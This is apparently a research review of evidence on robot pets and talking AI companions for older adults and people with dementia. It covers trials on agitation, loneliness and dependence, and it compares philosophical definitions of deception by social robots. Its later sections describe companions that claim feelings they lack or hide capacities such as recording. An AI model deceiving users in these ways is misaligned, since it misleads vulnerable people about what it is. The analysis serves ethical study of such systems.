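The cheaper Joy for All pets have less evidence behind them than PARO, although far more people own them. Bradwell and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, ran a four-month cluster-randomised trial before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. For this trial, Kim and Jeon calculate an effect size of 1.05 on psychiatric and behavioural symptoms, with less depression, anxiety and apathy among other changes. That is several times the effect of PARO in Queensland. The pandemic may have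 made the pets seem more effective, because residents have less company and less to do when homes restrict visits and activities.

Most trials took place in institutions, but Steven Albert and colleagues tested robot cats and dogs with 50 older people who lived at home and had a family carer. About half of them had dementia. One group chose a pet at the start, and the other received one after four weeks. Psychiatric News' *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) reports that scores for positive emotion rose from 40.7 to 45.9 with a pet and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 without one. Negative emotion did not differ. The pet group started 3 points lower, so some of its gain may be recovery from a low point. Only the carers provided scores, and they knew who had a pet.

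Even when participants did not play with the pets, they showed them to visitors and talked about them. An ordinary stuffed cat might prompt some of the same conversations. Albert and colleagues suggest testing this by giving the next control group a stuffed animal.

In a year-long trial sponsored by Sarasota Memorial Hospital in Florida, patients with dementia who had robotic pets left the hospital sooner and were more likely to return to their own homes, according to HealthDay's *Robotic pets help dementia patients recover and return home* (2026). Length of stay is harder to misjudge than mood, but it could still be biased if the staff who plan discharges know which patients have a robotic pet.

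Reviews disagree about whether live animals do better than toy or robotic ones. ARIIA's *Pet therapy* (2022), an Australian summary of evidence for dementia care, cites a review that found no difference on the major outcomes. *From Dogs to Robots* pooled 20 trials with 1,073 older adults and found that live dogs reduced depression more than PARO did. It is a network meta-analysis, which can rank two treatments that no trial compared directly by using trials of each against a control group, but the ranking is reliable only if those control groups are similar. Visiting dogs also usually come with a handler who stops to chat, and some programmes in the review added walking exercises or emotional support, none of which a person gets when left with the PARO seal on their lap for 15 minutes.

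### Who does badly with a robot pet

In Queensland, the working-seal group showed more anger than the usual-care group in weeks 1 and 5, with effect sizes of 0.20 and 0.26. The films suggested that a few residents accounted for most of this anger. Some disliked being interrupted, and others were upset when neighbours kept handling the seal or when the assistant took it away, but they did not seem angry at the seal itself. Homes could prevent much of this by asking residents before each session and by giving those who grow attached to a pet one of their own.

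A follow-up analysis of the Queensland trial found that people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more from PARO, as Bradley, Shanker and colleagues (2023) report in *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*. The follow-up recommended PARO only for people with low or moderate agitation. This is a problem for care homes, because staff most want help with residents who scream or hit.

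In the Norwegian trial, by contrast, quality of life held up better with PARO only among residents with severe dementia, who also took fewer psychiatric drugs than similar residents in the control group. The two trials measured different things, so both findings may be right. A nurse can also put a severely impaired person's hand on the seal and talk to them about it, whereas the Queensland residents had to use it alone.

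In a Spanish trial by Valentí-Soler and colleagues, day-centre participants who used PARO had worse quality of life than the control group (effect size 0.27). Kim and Jeon count only the nursing-home part of that trial as randomised, so the day-centre result is weak evidence of harm.

The best data on movement suggest that a robotic seal does not unsettle people with dementia and make them wander more. Residents in the Queensland trial wore armbands that recorded their steps and sleep. *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns* (2018) reports that after ten weeks, daytime steps had fallen more with the working seal than with usual care, and night-time steps had fallen more with the working seal than with the switched-off one. Sleep did not change. The drop at night probably means less restless pacing, but the daytime drop could also mean that residents got less exercise,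 which frail people need.

### The pooled evidence

Kim and Jeon reviewed 34 randomised trials of care robots with 2,476 participants, including children as well as older adults. Four trials of the robot seal PARO provided data on agitation. Their pooled effect size was 0.32 in PARO's favour, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.71, so the average effect could be zero. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.26 to 0.89, so a home that buys a PARO could see a large benefit or a small harm.

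Depression and quality of life also improved slightly on average, but both intervals included zero. The only pooled outcome whose interval excluded zero was neuropsychiatric symptoms, a broad group that includes agitation, anxiety and delusions (effect size 0.44, interval 0.03 to 0.84). This is not independent support for an effect on agitation, because four of the six trials behind it are the four that supplied the agitation data. The result is also fragile, losing statistical significance in five of the six cases when Kim and Jeon left out one trial at a time.

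Kim and Jeon graded the evidence with GRADE, a standard system that rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. They rated certainty low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for every other outcome. None of the 34 trials had a low overall risk of bias, partly because residents and staff can see whether a robot seal is moving and so can't be blinded to the treatment. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine clinical use. They see care robots as an addition to human care, used in sessions that staff support.

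Earlier reviews were more favourable. Ong and colleagues, whose results appear in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, pooled 14 studies and found a clear reduction in agitation, with an effect size of 0.38. That is close to Kim and Jeon's 0.32, so the two reviews differ mainly in how certain their estimates are. Kim and Jeon used a stricter method that widens the interval when there are few trials, and they took care not to count the same residents twice.

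For their agitation estimate of 0.32, Kim and Jeon used the Queensland comparison between the working seal and usual care, and left out the switched-off seal. A care home therefore cannot use the estimate to decide whether to buy a robot or a soft toy.

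## Talking companions and their effect on loneliness

Unlike a robot seal, a talking companion can ask a widow about her husband or suggest that she ring her daughter. It is less clear whether such conversations make her less lonely. In the most careful trial in older people, held in and around Tokyo, human operators wrote the robot's replies.

### The Tokyo trial

Murayama and Takase randomised 73 lonely people who lived alone. Thirty-six had a humanoid robot called BOCCO emo at home for four weeks, while the other 37 had no robot but could borrow one afterwards. Participants were 82 years old on average and nearly all were women, so the trial is a poor guide to how men would respond.

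When a participant spoke to the robot, her message went to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to speak. Operators worked in shifts around the clock. The robot also gave automatic greetings, quizzes and reminders about pills and meals, and relatives could send messages through it from a smartphone. Participants had an average of 5.5 exchanges a day with it.

The robot group's 3.1-point advantage in loneliness is an effect size of about 0.3, less than half the 0.7 that the trial was designed to detect. The robot group started 1.9 points lonelier than the control group and finished only 1.5 points less lonely than the control group, so part of its gain may be recovery from a worse start.

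Well-being also rose a little, while both groups had about 37 social contacts a month before and after. The interval for the difference ran from 7.6 fewer contacts to 7.8 more, so the trial could not rule out that the robot reduced or increased its users' human contact by about a fifth. Some users did say they showed the robot to friends or enjoyed talking to grandchildren through it.

SECOM paid for the trial and supplied the operator service jointly with another company. It had no part in the design or analysis, but its staff installed the robots and handed out the questionnaires, so participants' gratitude may have influenced their answers.

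### Human operators as a confound

A 90-year-old participant said that talking with a robot can feel mechanical, but that talking with BOCCO was like talking with a person. She was in effect talking with a person, because the robot came with a round-the-clock correspondence service. The trial compared the robot and service together against no intervention, so the correspondence may have produced most of the effect.

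Murayama and Takase expect their findings to apply to automated robots because people who use those robots describe similar experiences. This is weak evidence, since two groups can describe a robot in the same words and still differ in how lonely they are a month later. A better test would give everyone the same robot, with human operators answering half the participants and an LLM answering the rest.

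The distinction between human-operated and automated systems is important for reviews that pool trials. If a human-operated robot lowers loneliness by 6 points and an automated one has no effect, a review that averages the two would report a 3-point benefit from "social robots", which is wrong for both. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a 2026 review, guards against this by labelling each system as automated or partly supported by humans.

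Some reviews also include machines that do not talk. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* reports that six of its nine studies found significant reductions in loneliness, but one of the six is the New Zealand trial of PARO, a robot seal that the review treats as an AI application.

Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, pooled only randomised trials and found no significant effect on loneliness. There were three trials, the largest of which tested PARO. The pooled effect size was 0.67 in favour of the machines, with an interval from 2.57 in their favour to 1.23 against. That range includes both a very large benefit and serious harm, so the review does not establish whether talking companions work.

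Across seven trials, Gou and colleagues found a small improvement in depression, with an effect size of 0.25. It came mainly from programmes of mental exercises (0.40). Programmes meant to provide company had an effect size of only 0.07, with an interval that included zero. Structured activity may therefore help low mood more than company does, although one of the exercise programmes was a computer application rather than a companion.

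### Machines that converse on their own

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) excluded human-operated systems and people with cognitive impairment. Across ten studies, users' loneliness scores improved by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52) from before to after. There were too few good comparison groups to use, so this figure includes improvement that some users would have had without a machine.

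Satake and colleagues' method also allows a rough comparison with the Tokyo study. They divided the average change in scores by the standard deviation of the changes, which they estimated by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between scores before and after. The same calculation for the Tokyo robot group gives 0.36, almost exactly the average for automated systems. This only weakly suggests that the operators were not essential, because the studies differed in their participants, length and quality. Satake and colleagues rated only one of their 17 studies as high quality.

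The pooled figure also comes entirely from studies of older technology. Only one of the 17 studies used an LLM, and it could not be pooled because it did not report the necessary averages. Current companions hold much better conversations than most of the systems in the review, so the figure may underestimate their effect.

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested Pepper, a four-foot humanoid robot, in eight English care homes and one Japanese one. The robot generated its own speech, using stored knowledge about English, Indian or Japanese culture. One group of residents had this version, a second had a version with less cultural knowledge, and a third had ordinary care. Residents with a robot could use it in private for up to 18 hours over two weeks, while researchers nearby watched on video for safety.

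Only 33 residents completed the Pepper trial. On a loneliness scale from 8 to 32, the average fell from 16.8 to 15.8 in the two robot groups combined and rose from 15.7 to 16.5 with ordinary care. The difference between these changes is an effect size of nearly 0.4, at least as large as the one in Tokyo, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance. Reviews that list the trial as a failure overstate what it found.

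Emotional well-being did differ significantly, but about four-fifths of the gap arose because scores fell steeply among the ten residents who had no robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been unhappy to see neighbours get one. The researchers also tested a dozen outcomes, so one positive result would not be surprising even if Pepper had no effect.

*The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a three-month study in Nebraska by Valerie Jones and colleagues. The 34 participants, all over 50 and living alone, were to use an Amazon Echo voice assistant, with or without a screen, for at least half an hour a day. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* gives the average loneliness score as 1.85 before and 1.65 after, a drop of a third of a standard deviation. There was no comparison group without a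 device. The drop was larger with the video version, and one participant's story suggests a reason. Richard, as Bennett calls him, used his Echo to call a niece he had not seen for a long time. If calls like that produced the benefit, the Echo helped more by connecting people with each other than by acting as a companion.

The most favourable recent result comes from a study of Korean care robots. *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026) compared 30 older people living alone who had a robot for two months with 30 who did not. According to Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, social isolation, loneliness and depression all improved more in the group with the robot. Zhang and Qin do not describe the allocation as random, so the groups may have differed from the start. In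 interviews, users said the robot had restored their daily routine and kept them company.

Such gains may not last. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* describes a study by Lee and colleagues of another Korean robot, the Hyodol doll. Its users had fewer symptoms of depression after three months, but the improvement had gone by six months. The Tokyo, Pepper and care-robot studies had all ended by two months.

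### Pilots of newer systems, and trials without results

Most studies of LLM companions in older people are small and lack a control group. Zhang and Qin describe one in which 20 people had three conversations with ChatGPT over two weeks and generally found it engaging and supportive. In another, Zachary Palace and colleagues enrolled 28 people in a four-week test of an AI voice companion. Palace is the medical director of the Bronx residence that uses Meela. Depression and anxiety fell among the 23 people who finished, especially those whose symptoms were worst at the start, but the study did not establish an effect on loneliness.

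Suraj Samtani, a psychologist at the Australian university UNSW, reports that loneliness fell by 16% among 12 Sydney care-home residents who spent five weeks with an AI companion called Viv. From a starting score of 50 on the 20–80 scale, that would be a drop of 8 points, more than twice the improvement in the Tokyo robot group. But UNSW does not mention a control group, and with only 12 residents, two or three having a better month could account for much of the change. Some residents could not hear Viv well or did not share a language with it, and several said they preferred real people.

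Improving an AI companion's conversation may not be enough to make it a better companion. Zhang and Qin report that when researchers upgraded a companion robot with the LLM GPT-4o, it responded faster and was more natural to talk to, but ratings of its companionship hardly changed.

Two randomised trials could have provided more conclusive evidence, but neither has posted results. Baycrest's trial of ElliQ enrolled only about half of its planned 100 participants. Its design included a further assessment about nine weeks after the first group returned the robot, which could have shown whether any benefit lasted or whether people felt worse without it.

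Huang, Qie and Sun (2025), in *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly*, registered a trial of about 400 older people in rural Jiangsu, China. They planned to randomise whole villages, with half of the participants having at least one free conversation a day with an AI companion for six months and the other half carrying on as usual. The six months were due to end in June 2026, but the registry entry still lists the trial as in development. The entry doesn't give the number of villages, so the trial's precision is hard to judge.

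### Who was left out

Trials of talking companions mostly exclude the kind of people who took part in trials of robot pets. In Tokyo, Murayama and Takase excluded anyone officially certified as needing long-term care, and staff visited applicants at home to check for signs of impairment. In the Pepper trial, care staff nominated residents they thought suitable, and researchers then screened them for cognition, aggression and frailty. The researchers later excluded 12 more, mainly because of memory problems.

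Baycrest was less strict. It excluded people who scored below 18 out of 30 on a common test of memory and orientation, a cutoff that could admit people with milder dementia. UNSW's pilot included a resident with dementia, whom Samtani calls Rose. She often talked to Viv about her traumatic childhood and the loss of her mother, sometimes for two hours, and Viv kept responding when she repeated herself.

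Rose's case shows that such conversations are possible, but dementia makes them harder. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* describes a Canadian pilot in which 19 people with Alzheimer's disease talked to a robot called Ludwig. They generally liked it, although the conversations were shorter than those with a person and contained more misunderstandings. Most of the evidence on talking companions comes from people who would not live on a dementia ward, so a care home cannot use it to choose between PARO and a talking companion for its residents with dementia.

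### Relief that does not build up

Experiments with younger adults have stronger comparison conditions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, compared talking to an AI companion with other ways of spending the time. According to De Freitas's 2026 review of this and other work, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or doing nothing, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

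Over a week of daily use, people felt less lonely after each conversation, but the benefit did not accumulate from one day to the next. Suppose a man scores 50 on a loneliness scale every morning and 45 after his daily chat. A researcher who measures him just before and after each chat will find a 5-point improvement every day, but one who measures him only on the first and last mornings will find no improvement.

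Both results can be worth having. Five points of relief every evening could mean a lot to someone who dreads the evenings. But he would need the companion every day to keep getting that relief, and telling his family that he had become less lonely would mislead them.

This kind of relief probably extends to older people who can hear and follow the conversation, since it doesn't seem to depend on being young. The effect may differ in size, though, because someone who types easily on a phone has a smoother conversation than an 85-year-old who keeps asking a smart speaker to repeat itself.

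### A chatbot against a stranger

A longer Canadian trial produced a less favourable result. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomised 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. One group texted another first-year student they did not know. Another chatted with "Sam", an AI chatbot the researchers designed to be an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

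Only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Chatting with Sam did no more for loneliness than writing in a journal, although it left students in a less negative mood. This fits De Freitas's finding that the relief does not last. With roughly 100 students in each group, the trial could still have missed a small benefit.

De Freitas raises two objections. First, the students in the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which could have given them a head start. Second, it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, and if it didn't, it was a poor test of companionship. Both objections weaken the comparison between Sam and a person, but only the second helps explain why talking to Sam did no better than writing a sentence in a journal.

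Unlike isolated older people, first-year students are surrounded by potential friends, and a stranger who texts them may become someone to have lunch with. Dunn herself suggests that AI companions could be more valuable to elderly people with fewer such chances. On the other hand, someone with few contacts may gain even more from a new human one. The student trial doesn't show which is true, but it compared a chatbot with a human stranger, a comparison that trials in older people have neglected. Buyers can already choose between the two, because there are programmes in which volunteers telephone older people.

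Two other trials reached different results. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. In *A longitudinal randomized control study of companion chatbot use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomised 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. The results may differ because of the control groups, since playing a word game every day also gives people a routine and a sense of taking part in something.

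### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think AI companions relieve loneliness because users feel heard, meaning they sense that someone understands and cares about what they say. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, they tested this against the explanation that users simply enjoy a chatbot that performs well by replying promptly, keeping track of the conversation and knowing its subject. Feeling heard accounted for more of the relief than the chatbot's performance did.

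This kind of analysis tests whether a companion makes people feel more heard, and then whether those who feel more heard are also less lonely. It cannot fully establish that feeling heard reduces loneliness, because someone whose loneliness has just lifted may remember the conversation more warmly and therefore report feeling heard.

The student trial is a problem for the theory, at least as an account of lasting change. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but only the human partners reduced loneliness. Sam's empathy may not have made students feel heard, perhaps because they discounted kind words from a program. Students were also more likely to offer support in return when they texted a person, and Li suggests this may have reduced their loneliness by making them feel that they mattered to someone.

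If Li is right, a companion that only listens does not give older people the feeling of being needed, which many of them have lost. Kim Ji-hee heard much the same from the Koreans she interviewed before she gave the Hyodol doll the character of a dependent grandchild. But a user who strokes the doll's head is not actually helping anyone, and it is unclear whether feeling needed relieves loneliness as well when the need is simulated.

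Seeing the machine as a person may also influence its effect on loneliness. Satake and colleagues describe a study of voice assistants in which lonelier participants were more likely to greet the device as if it were a person, and those who did so later became less lonely. Guingrich and Graziano's participants reported larger effects on their human relationships when they saw the chatbot as more humanlike. Researchers did not randomly assign how participants saw the machine in either study, so the results may reflect a readiness to connect that some participants already had.

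### Heavy use and dependence

The main trial evidence on dependence comes from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomised 981 adults to typed or spoken versions of ChatGPT, and to different kinds of conversation, for four weeks. Participants who used it more each day tended to end up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people. Spoken versions at first seemed better than typed ones for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

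The trial randomised the type of chatbot, but participants largely chose how much to use it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but people who were becoming lonelier may also have used the chatbot more. De Freitas also points out that the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the average participant would have been better off without a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less human interaction, but the direction of cause is uncertain there too.

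To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would need to randomly assign how much people use a companion, for example by limiting some users to 15 minutes a day. They would also need to count users' contacts with other people, because the harm probably depends on what the conversations replace. UNSW reports that care-home residents spend close to half their time alone and that staff typically have about 30 minutes a day for each of them. Rose's two hours with Viv probably replaced time alone, but a woman living at home who gave up her card game to talk to her device for two hours would lose time with other people.

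Older people may also become attached to a companion that they cannot keep. De Freitas cites surveys in which users of the chatbot Replika expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. Papadopoulos and colleagues set aside time after the Pepper trial to support residents who missed the robot. Neither they nor Murayama and Takase measured dependence, and two to four weeks is a short time for it to develop.

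## What counts as deception by a companion

People can become attached to a companion without being mistaken about what it is. Saslow (2026), in *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot*, describes Jan Worrell, who was 85 and living alone on the Washington coast when firefighters set up an ElliQ in her home. One of them told her she would love "her", and Worrell replied that the device was an "it". When a storm later cut the power and the device slumped forward, she worried about it more than about flooding. By then she was calling it "she", and she told friends that seeing it so lifeless had broken her heart. But she also described her household as "me and my robot".

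Worrell is fond of something she knows is an object. Pretending doesn't change what a person believes either, as when a grandmother offers a robot dog a biscuit to amuse a child. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) defines anthropomorphism as the human tendency to attribute human qualities, such as emotions and intentions, to things that are not human. People do this with little encouragement. They may name a robot vacuum cleaner, as Babel, Saunderson and Rismani mention in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, but few of them think it knows its name.

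Deception requires a false belief. Someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has lied but hasn't deceived anyone. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) take this distinction from the philosopher Thomas Carson in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* Writers on robots disagree about which false beliefs count and whether anyone must have meant to cause them.

### Rival definitions

Mark Coeckelbergh's *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015) identifies three assumptions behind the usual complaint that emotional robots are deceptive: that they intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of entity they are not. Later definitions of deception differ mainly in which of these assumptions they keep.

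Matthias (2015), in *Robot Lies in Health Care*, is concerned with users who misunderstand what a machine can do, for example older people who use conversational systems. Matthias considers it a kind of deception when a robot seems to have mental or emotional capacities it lacks. Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, count it as deception only if someone intentionally makes people believe that a robot is a real person or animal. Sharkey and Sharkey do not require intention. For them, a person is deceived if she believes that a robot has feelings or cares about her.

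Every two of these definitions disagree about at least one case:

| Case | Matthias | Sorell and Draper | Sharkey and Sharkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman knows her robot seal is a machine but believes it is fond of her | deception | no deception | deception |
| A man with dementia takes a toy doll for a real baby | no deception | no deception | deception |
| Engineers watch a robot act sad, and none of them believes it | deception | no deception | no deception |
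| A company builds a chatbot to pass as a woman, and a user believes it | deception | deception | deception |

Sorell and Draper argue that PARO, a robotic seal, involves no deception, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that the makers had no such intention, but still call it deception when PARO's looks and behaviour give some users the illusion that it has a mind.

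Sharkey and Sharkey's best example of deception without intention is the baby doll. Toy makers design these dolls for children, and carers give them to people with dementia to prompt memories and conversation. Some people with dementia come to believe the doll is a real baby, try to feed it, and give up their own bed so that it can sleep well. Sharkey and Sharkey also point to the viceroy butterfly, which is good to eat but deceives birds without intending to, because it has the markings of a species they recognise as inedible.

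If deception doesn't require intention, something else must distinguish it from a mistake. A man who takes a coat on a hook for a burglar has not been deceived by the coat. One possible test is whether an appearance has lasted because it misleads, as a butterfly's markings have survived because they fool birds. A robot's large eyes and soft cries may likewise survive from one model to the next because customers buy the robots that seem to love them. The illusion would then have a function, and could count as deception even if no designer intended it.

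Makers also find it harder to deny that a deception is intentional as evidence of its effects accumulates. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) call deception intentional when the deceiver is aware that a feature will raise false expectations. A company that has read about residents feeding its robot cats knows that the meowing can raise such expectations. If it keeps the meowing in the next model, the deception may then be intentional, even if it was unintentional in the first.

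Sharkey and Sharkey think Sorell and Draper set the bar for deception too high, because people rarely mistake a robot for a real animal. But in dementia care such mistakes are common. For *Robot Dilemmas*, Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues interviewed 93 people working in 13 Swedish nursing homes and found that residents often took robot cats and dogs for live ones. One woman praised her cat for being so calm and kept water and cat food in her room for it. Staff said the cat was permanently switched off. Its fur and shape were apparently enough to convince her, so removing a robot's movements and sounds would not always prevent the false belief.

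### Deception as a joint performance

Coeckelbergh (2018), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, doubts that "deception" is the right word, because users are not a passive audience. On this account, the designer, the user and the machine produce the performance together, and the setting shapes it. The usual view instead treats a robot's designer like a stage magician, who knows how the trick works while the audience sees an illusion. On that view, the illusion is acceptable as long as the audience knows, outside the theatre, that it was a trick.

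Staff at one of the Swedish homes gently toss a robot cat into a resident's lap, so that it seems to have come looking for company. A definition of deception based only on the robot's design would miss this, because the staff create the impression. An assistant nurse in the same study recalls a resident who was given a robot cat as if it were alive. The resident noticed that its ears felt like plastic and suggested taking it to a vet. On realising what it was, the resident asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?" The resident was objecting to how the staff had presented the cat.

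Coeckelbergh holds that the performance succeeds when the user experiences the robot as having emotions, and fails when other people, or the same user later, say the emotions are not real. Suppose a resident believes until she dies that her robot cat has emotions, and nobody contradicts her. Sharkey and Sharkey would say she was deceived throughout, whereas Coeckelbergh would call the performance a success and ask whether it was good for her.

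This approach describes what happens on a ward better than the other definitions do. Its weakness is that some facts about the cat don't depend on anyone's experience. The cat does not need food, so a resident who lies awake because she forgot to feed it has no reason to worry. We can't say this without the notion of a false belief.

### Claims about the world, missing feelings and hidden capacities

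In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher treats a robot's words, gestures and features of its appearance as signals. A signal is deceptive if it violates the expectations people normally attach to it and serves some further purpose, whether the robot's or someone else's. Danaher distinguishes three types of deception by what the signal is about.

**External state deception** misrepresents the world outside the robot. For example, a talking companion might tell a widow that her daughter had phoned when she had not. **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, such as a robot seal's pleasure at being stroked. **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity that the robot has. For example, a robot might turn its eyes away as if to give its user privacy while a concealed camera keeps filming.

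Recording is not deceptive in itself. OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023) quotes Worrell's son saying that ElliQ's makers "are collecting data on everything that happens in this room", including when his mother goes to bed. He disliked this, but he knew about it. Having a device lower its head and dim its light as if asleep while its microphone stayed on would be hidden state deception.

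A user with dementia may forget that she agreed to let her Hyodol doll pass on recordings, and confide in it as she would in a grandchild. The company has concealed nothing, so there may be no deception under Danaher's definition. Under the definition Sharkey and Sharkey use, her belief that nobody else will hear matters most.

Danaher argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception. People judge each other's feelings by behaviour because they cannot look into each other's minds, and Danaher thinks they should judge robots the same way. If a robot's behaviour is complete and consistent enough, its users are entitled to treat the feeling as genuine. Eyes painted on a robot fail this test because the robot cannot describe what its user is wearing or follow her with its gaze. The argument addresses what counts as evidence of a feeling but leaves open what feelings are.

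Current companions do badly even by this standard. A robot seal that cries when stroked shows only a small part of how an animal behaves towards someone it is attached to. The argument itself also has a problem, because the same words can have different explanations. When a friend says she is worried, the best explanation is usually that she is, but when a scripted device says so, the best explanation is that a programmer typed the words, so they are no evidence of worry.

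### How people with dementia see robots

Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, reviewed 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia spent time with a robot. The studies used 21 different robots, more than half of them shaped like animals or other creatures. The review groups people's responses into six patterns:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
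| Seeing a living body | People thought a robot that was switched off might be "sick" |
| Seeing an age or gender | Someone judged the humanoid robot Pepper to be eleven or twelve years old |
| Seeing a mind | A hospital patient, Max, took PARO's nods and coos to mean that it liked him |
| Giving it a social role | A participant took books off a shelf and discussed literature with a robot as if it were a student |
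| Caring for it | A woman with severe dementia seemed to check a crying baby robot's nappy |
| Wavering about what it is | One person took a robot cat for a machine on some days and a real cat on others |

Most of these responses do not prove that anyone was deceived, because people without dementia also name robots, scold them and feel sorry for them. One resident felt sympathy for a robot cat but knew it wasn't alive. She said that it had two broken legs, then added, "Good job it's not real!"

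In other cases, it is harder to tell whether someone is deceived or pretending. A caregiver recalled a woman who enjoyed feeding a Joy for All robotic cat. She may have believed it was hungry, or she may have been pretending. In another study, some people thought the cat's meowing meant that it wanted something, and became distressed when they could not provide it. They were probably not pretending, since people can usually stop pretending when it becomes unpleasant.

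One person's belief about whether a robot cat was alive changed from day to day, influenced by its purring and breathing movements. Beliefs can also shift within a single conversation. One hospital patient told PARO, a robot seal, that he loved it and, while scratching its tummy, said, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." If a researcher had asked him whether the seal was alive and recorded only yes or no, the record would have left out most of how he saw it.

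On Matthias's definition, these shifts make no difference, because the robot suggests the same capacities every day. Sorell and Draper could find deception only on days when the user takes the cat for a real one, and only if somebody intended it. Sharkey and Sharkey could also find it on days when the user knows the cat is a machine but thinks it is fond of him. Coeckelbergh's account fits the shifts easily, since a performance can succeed one day and fail the next.

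#### Two kinds of thinking

Wang and colleagues find that none of the existing definitions captures whether the person chose to go along with the illusion. They propose an explanation based on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking that relies on familiar patterns (Type 1) from slower thinking that checks the first impression (Type 2). A robotic cat's purr and soft fur suggest a real cat, but on reflection a person can recognise that it runs on batteries. Someone who recognises this and still talks to the cat is willingly suspending disbelief, like a theatregoer who weeps for a character.

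Dementia can weaken the second step, more on some days than on others. The first impression then goes uncorrected and becomes a false belief. Wang and colleagues see deception as a problem at this point because the person has not agreed to any make-believe.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by asking people twice what the robot is, once just after it purrs and once after it has been still for a minute. If the explanation is right, more of them should call it a machine the second time. Even then, carers would often have to guess which kind of thinking lay behind a response. The review's evidence comes mostly from what researchers and carers noticed, rather than from people with dementia describing their own experience. Where the studies reported severity, more than half of the participants had mild dementia, but several of the studies suggest that people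 in later stages are easier to deceive.

#### What people were told

Only seven of the 26 studies describe how staff or researchers first introduced the robot. They called it a robot in four studies, left its nature open in two, and treated it like a human baby in one. In one of the two studies that left it open, staff introduced the same robot, Sanne, as a floor cleaner seven times and as a cat six times.

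Thirteen studies report how staff talked about the robot during sessions. In eight they explained that it was a machine, in five they kept up the illusion, and some did both. A care worker told Max that PARO was a social robot with sensors in its whiskers, but someone also told him, "I think it likes you." Max's belief that the seal liked him may have come partly from the staff. Most of the studies give too little detail to tell whether such beliefs came from the robot itself or from what people said about it.

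None of the 26 studies reports telling participants the truth afterwards. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether researchers had skipped this step or just left it out of their papers.

Remote-controlled robots can mislead people about who is speaking. In one study, researchers explained twice that somebody in another room would talk through the robot. In another study, the speakers often used a voice changer to sound more like a child, so a listener who knew she was talking to a person could still be wrong about that person's age.

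There is less evidence about older people without dementia. van Maris and colleagues studied 14 residents of two retirement villages, each of whom had eight sessions with the robot Pepper over four weeks. Ten saw Pepper both with and without displays of emotion, and four saw it only without. The displays made no clear difference to how much people accepted the robot or became attached to it. But the researchers measured deception only indirectly, through attitudes such as these. A resident could believe that Pepper was truly happy without liking it more, so the study does not show whether the displays deceived anyone.

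### Companions that say they have feelings

A robot pet can only imply that it has feelings, while a talking companion can assert it. Babel and colleagues distinguish four levels of anthropomorphic deception by what a system claims about itself:

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | claims no human features | "Beep. Boop." |
| 1, transparent | has human features but admits to being a machine | "I'm just a machine" |
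| 2, implicit | hints at a mind and leaves the user to infer it | "I'll think about it" |
| 3, explicit | claims emotions, desires or a lasting self | "I love our chats" |

The levels concern likeness to humans, but a robot seal's contented cry is similar to level 2 because the user decides for herself what it means. Level 3 leaves less to her interpretation because the device claims to have a particular feeling. If it runs on an LLM, she can also ask whether the claim is sincere and receive a reassuring answer.

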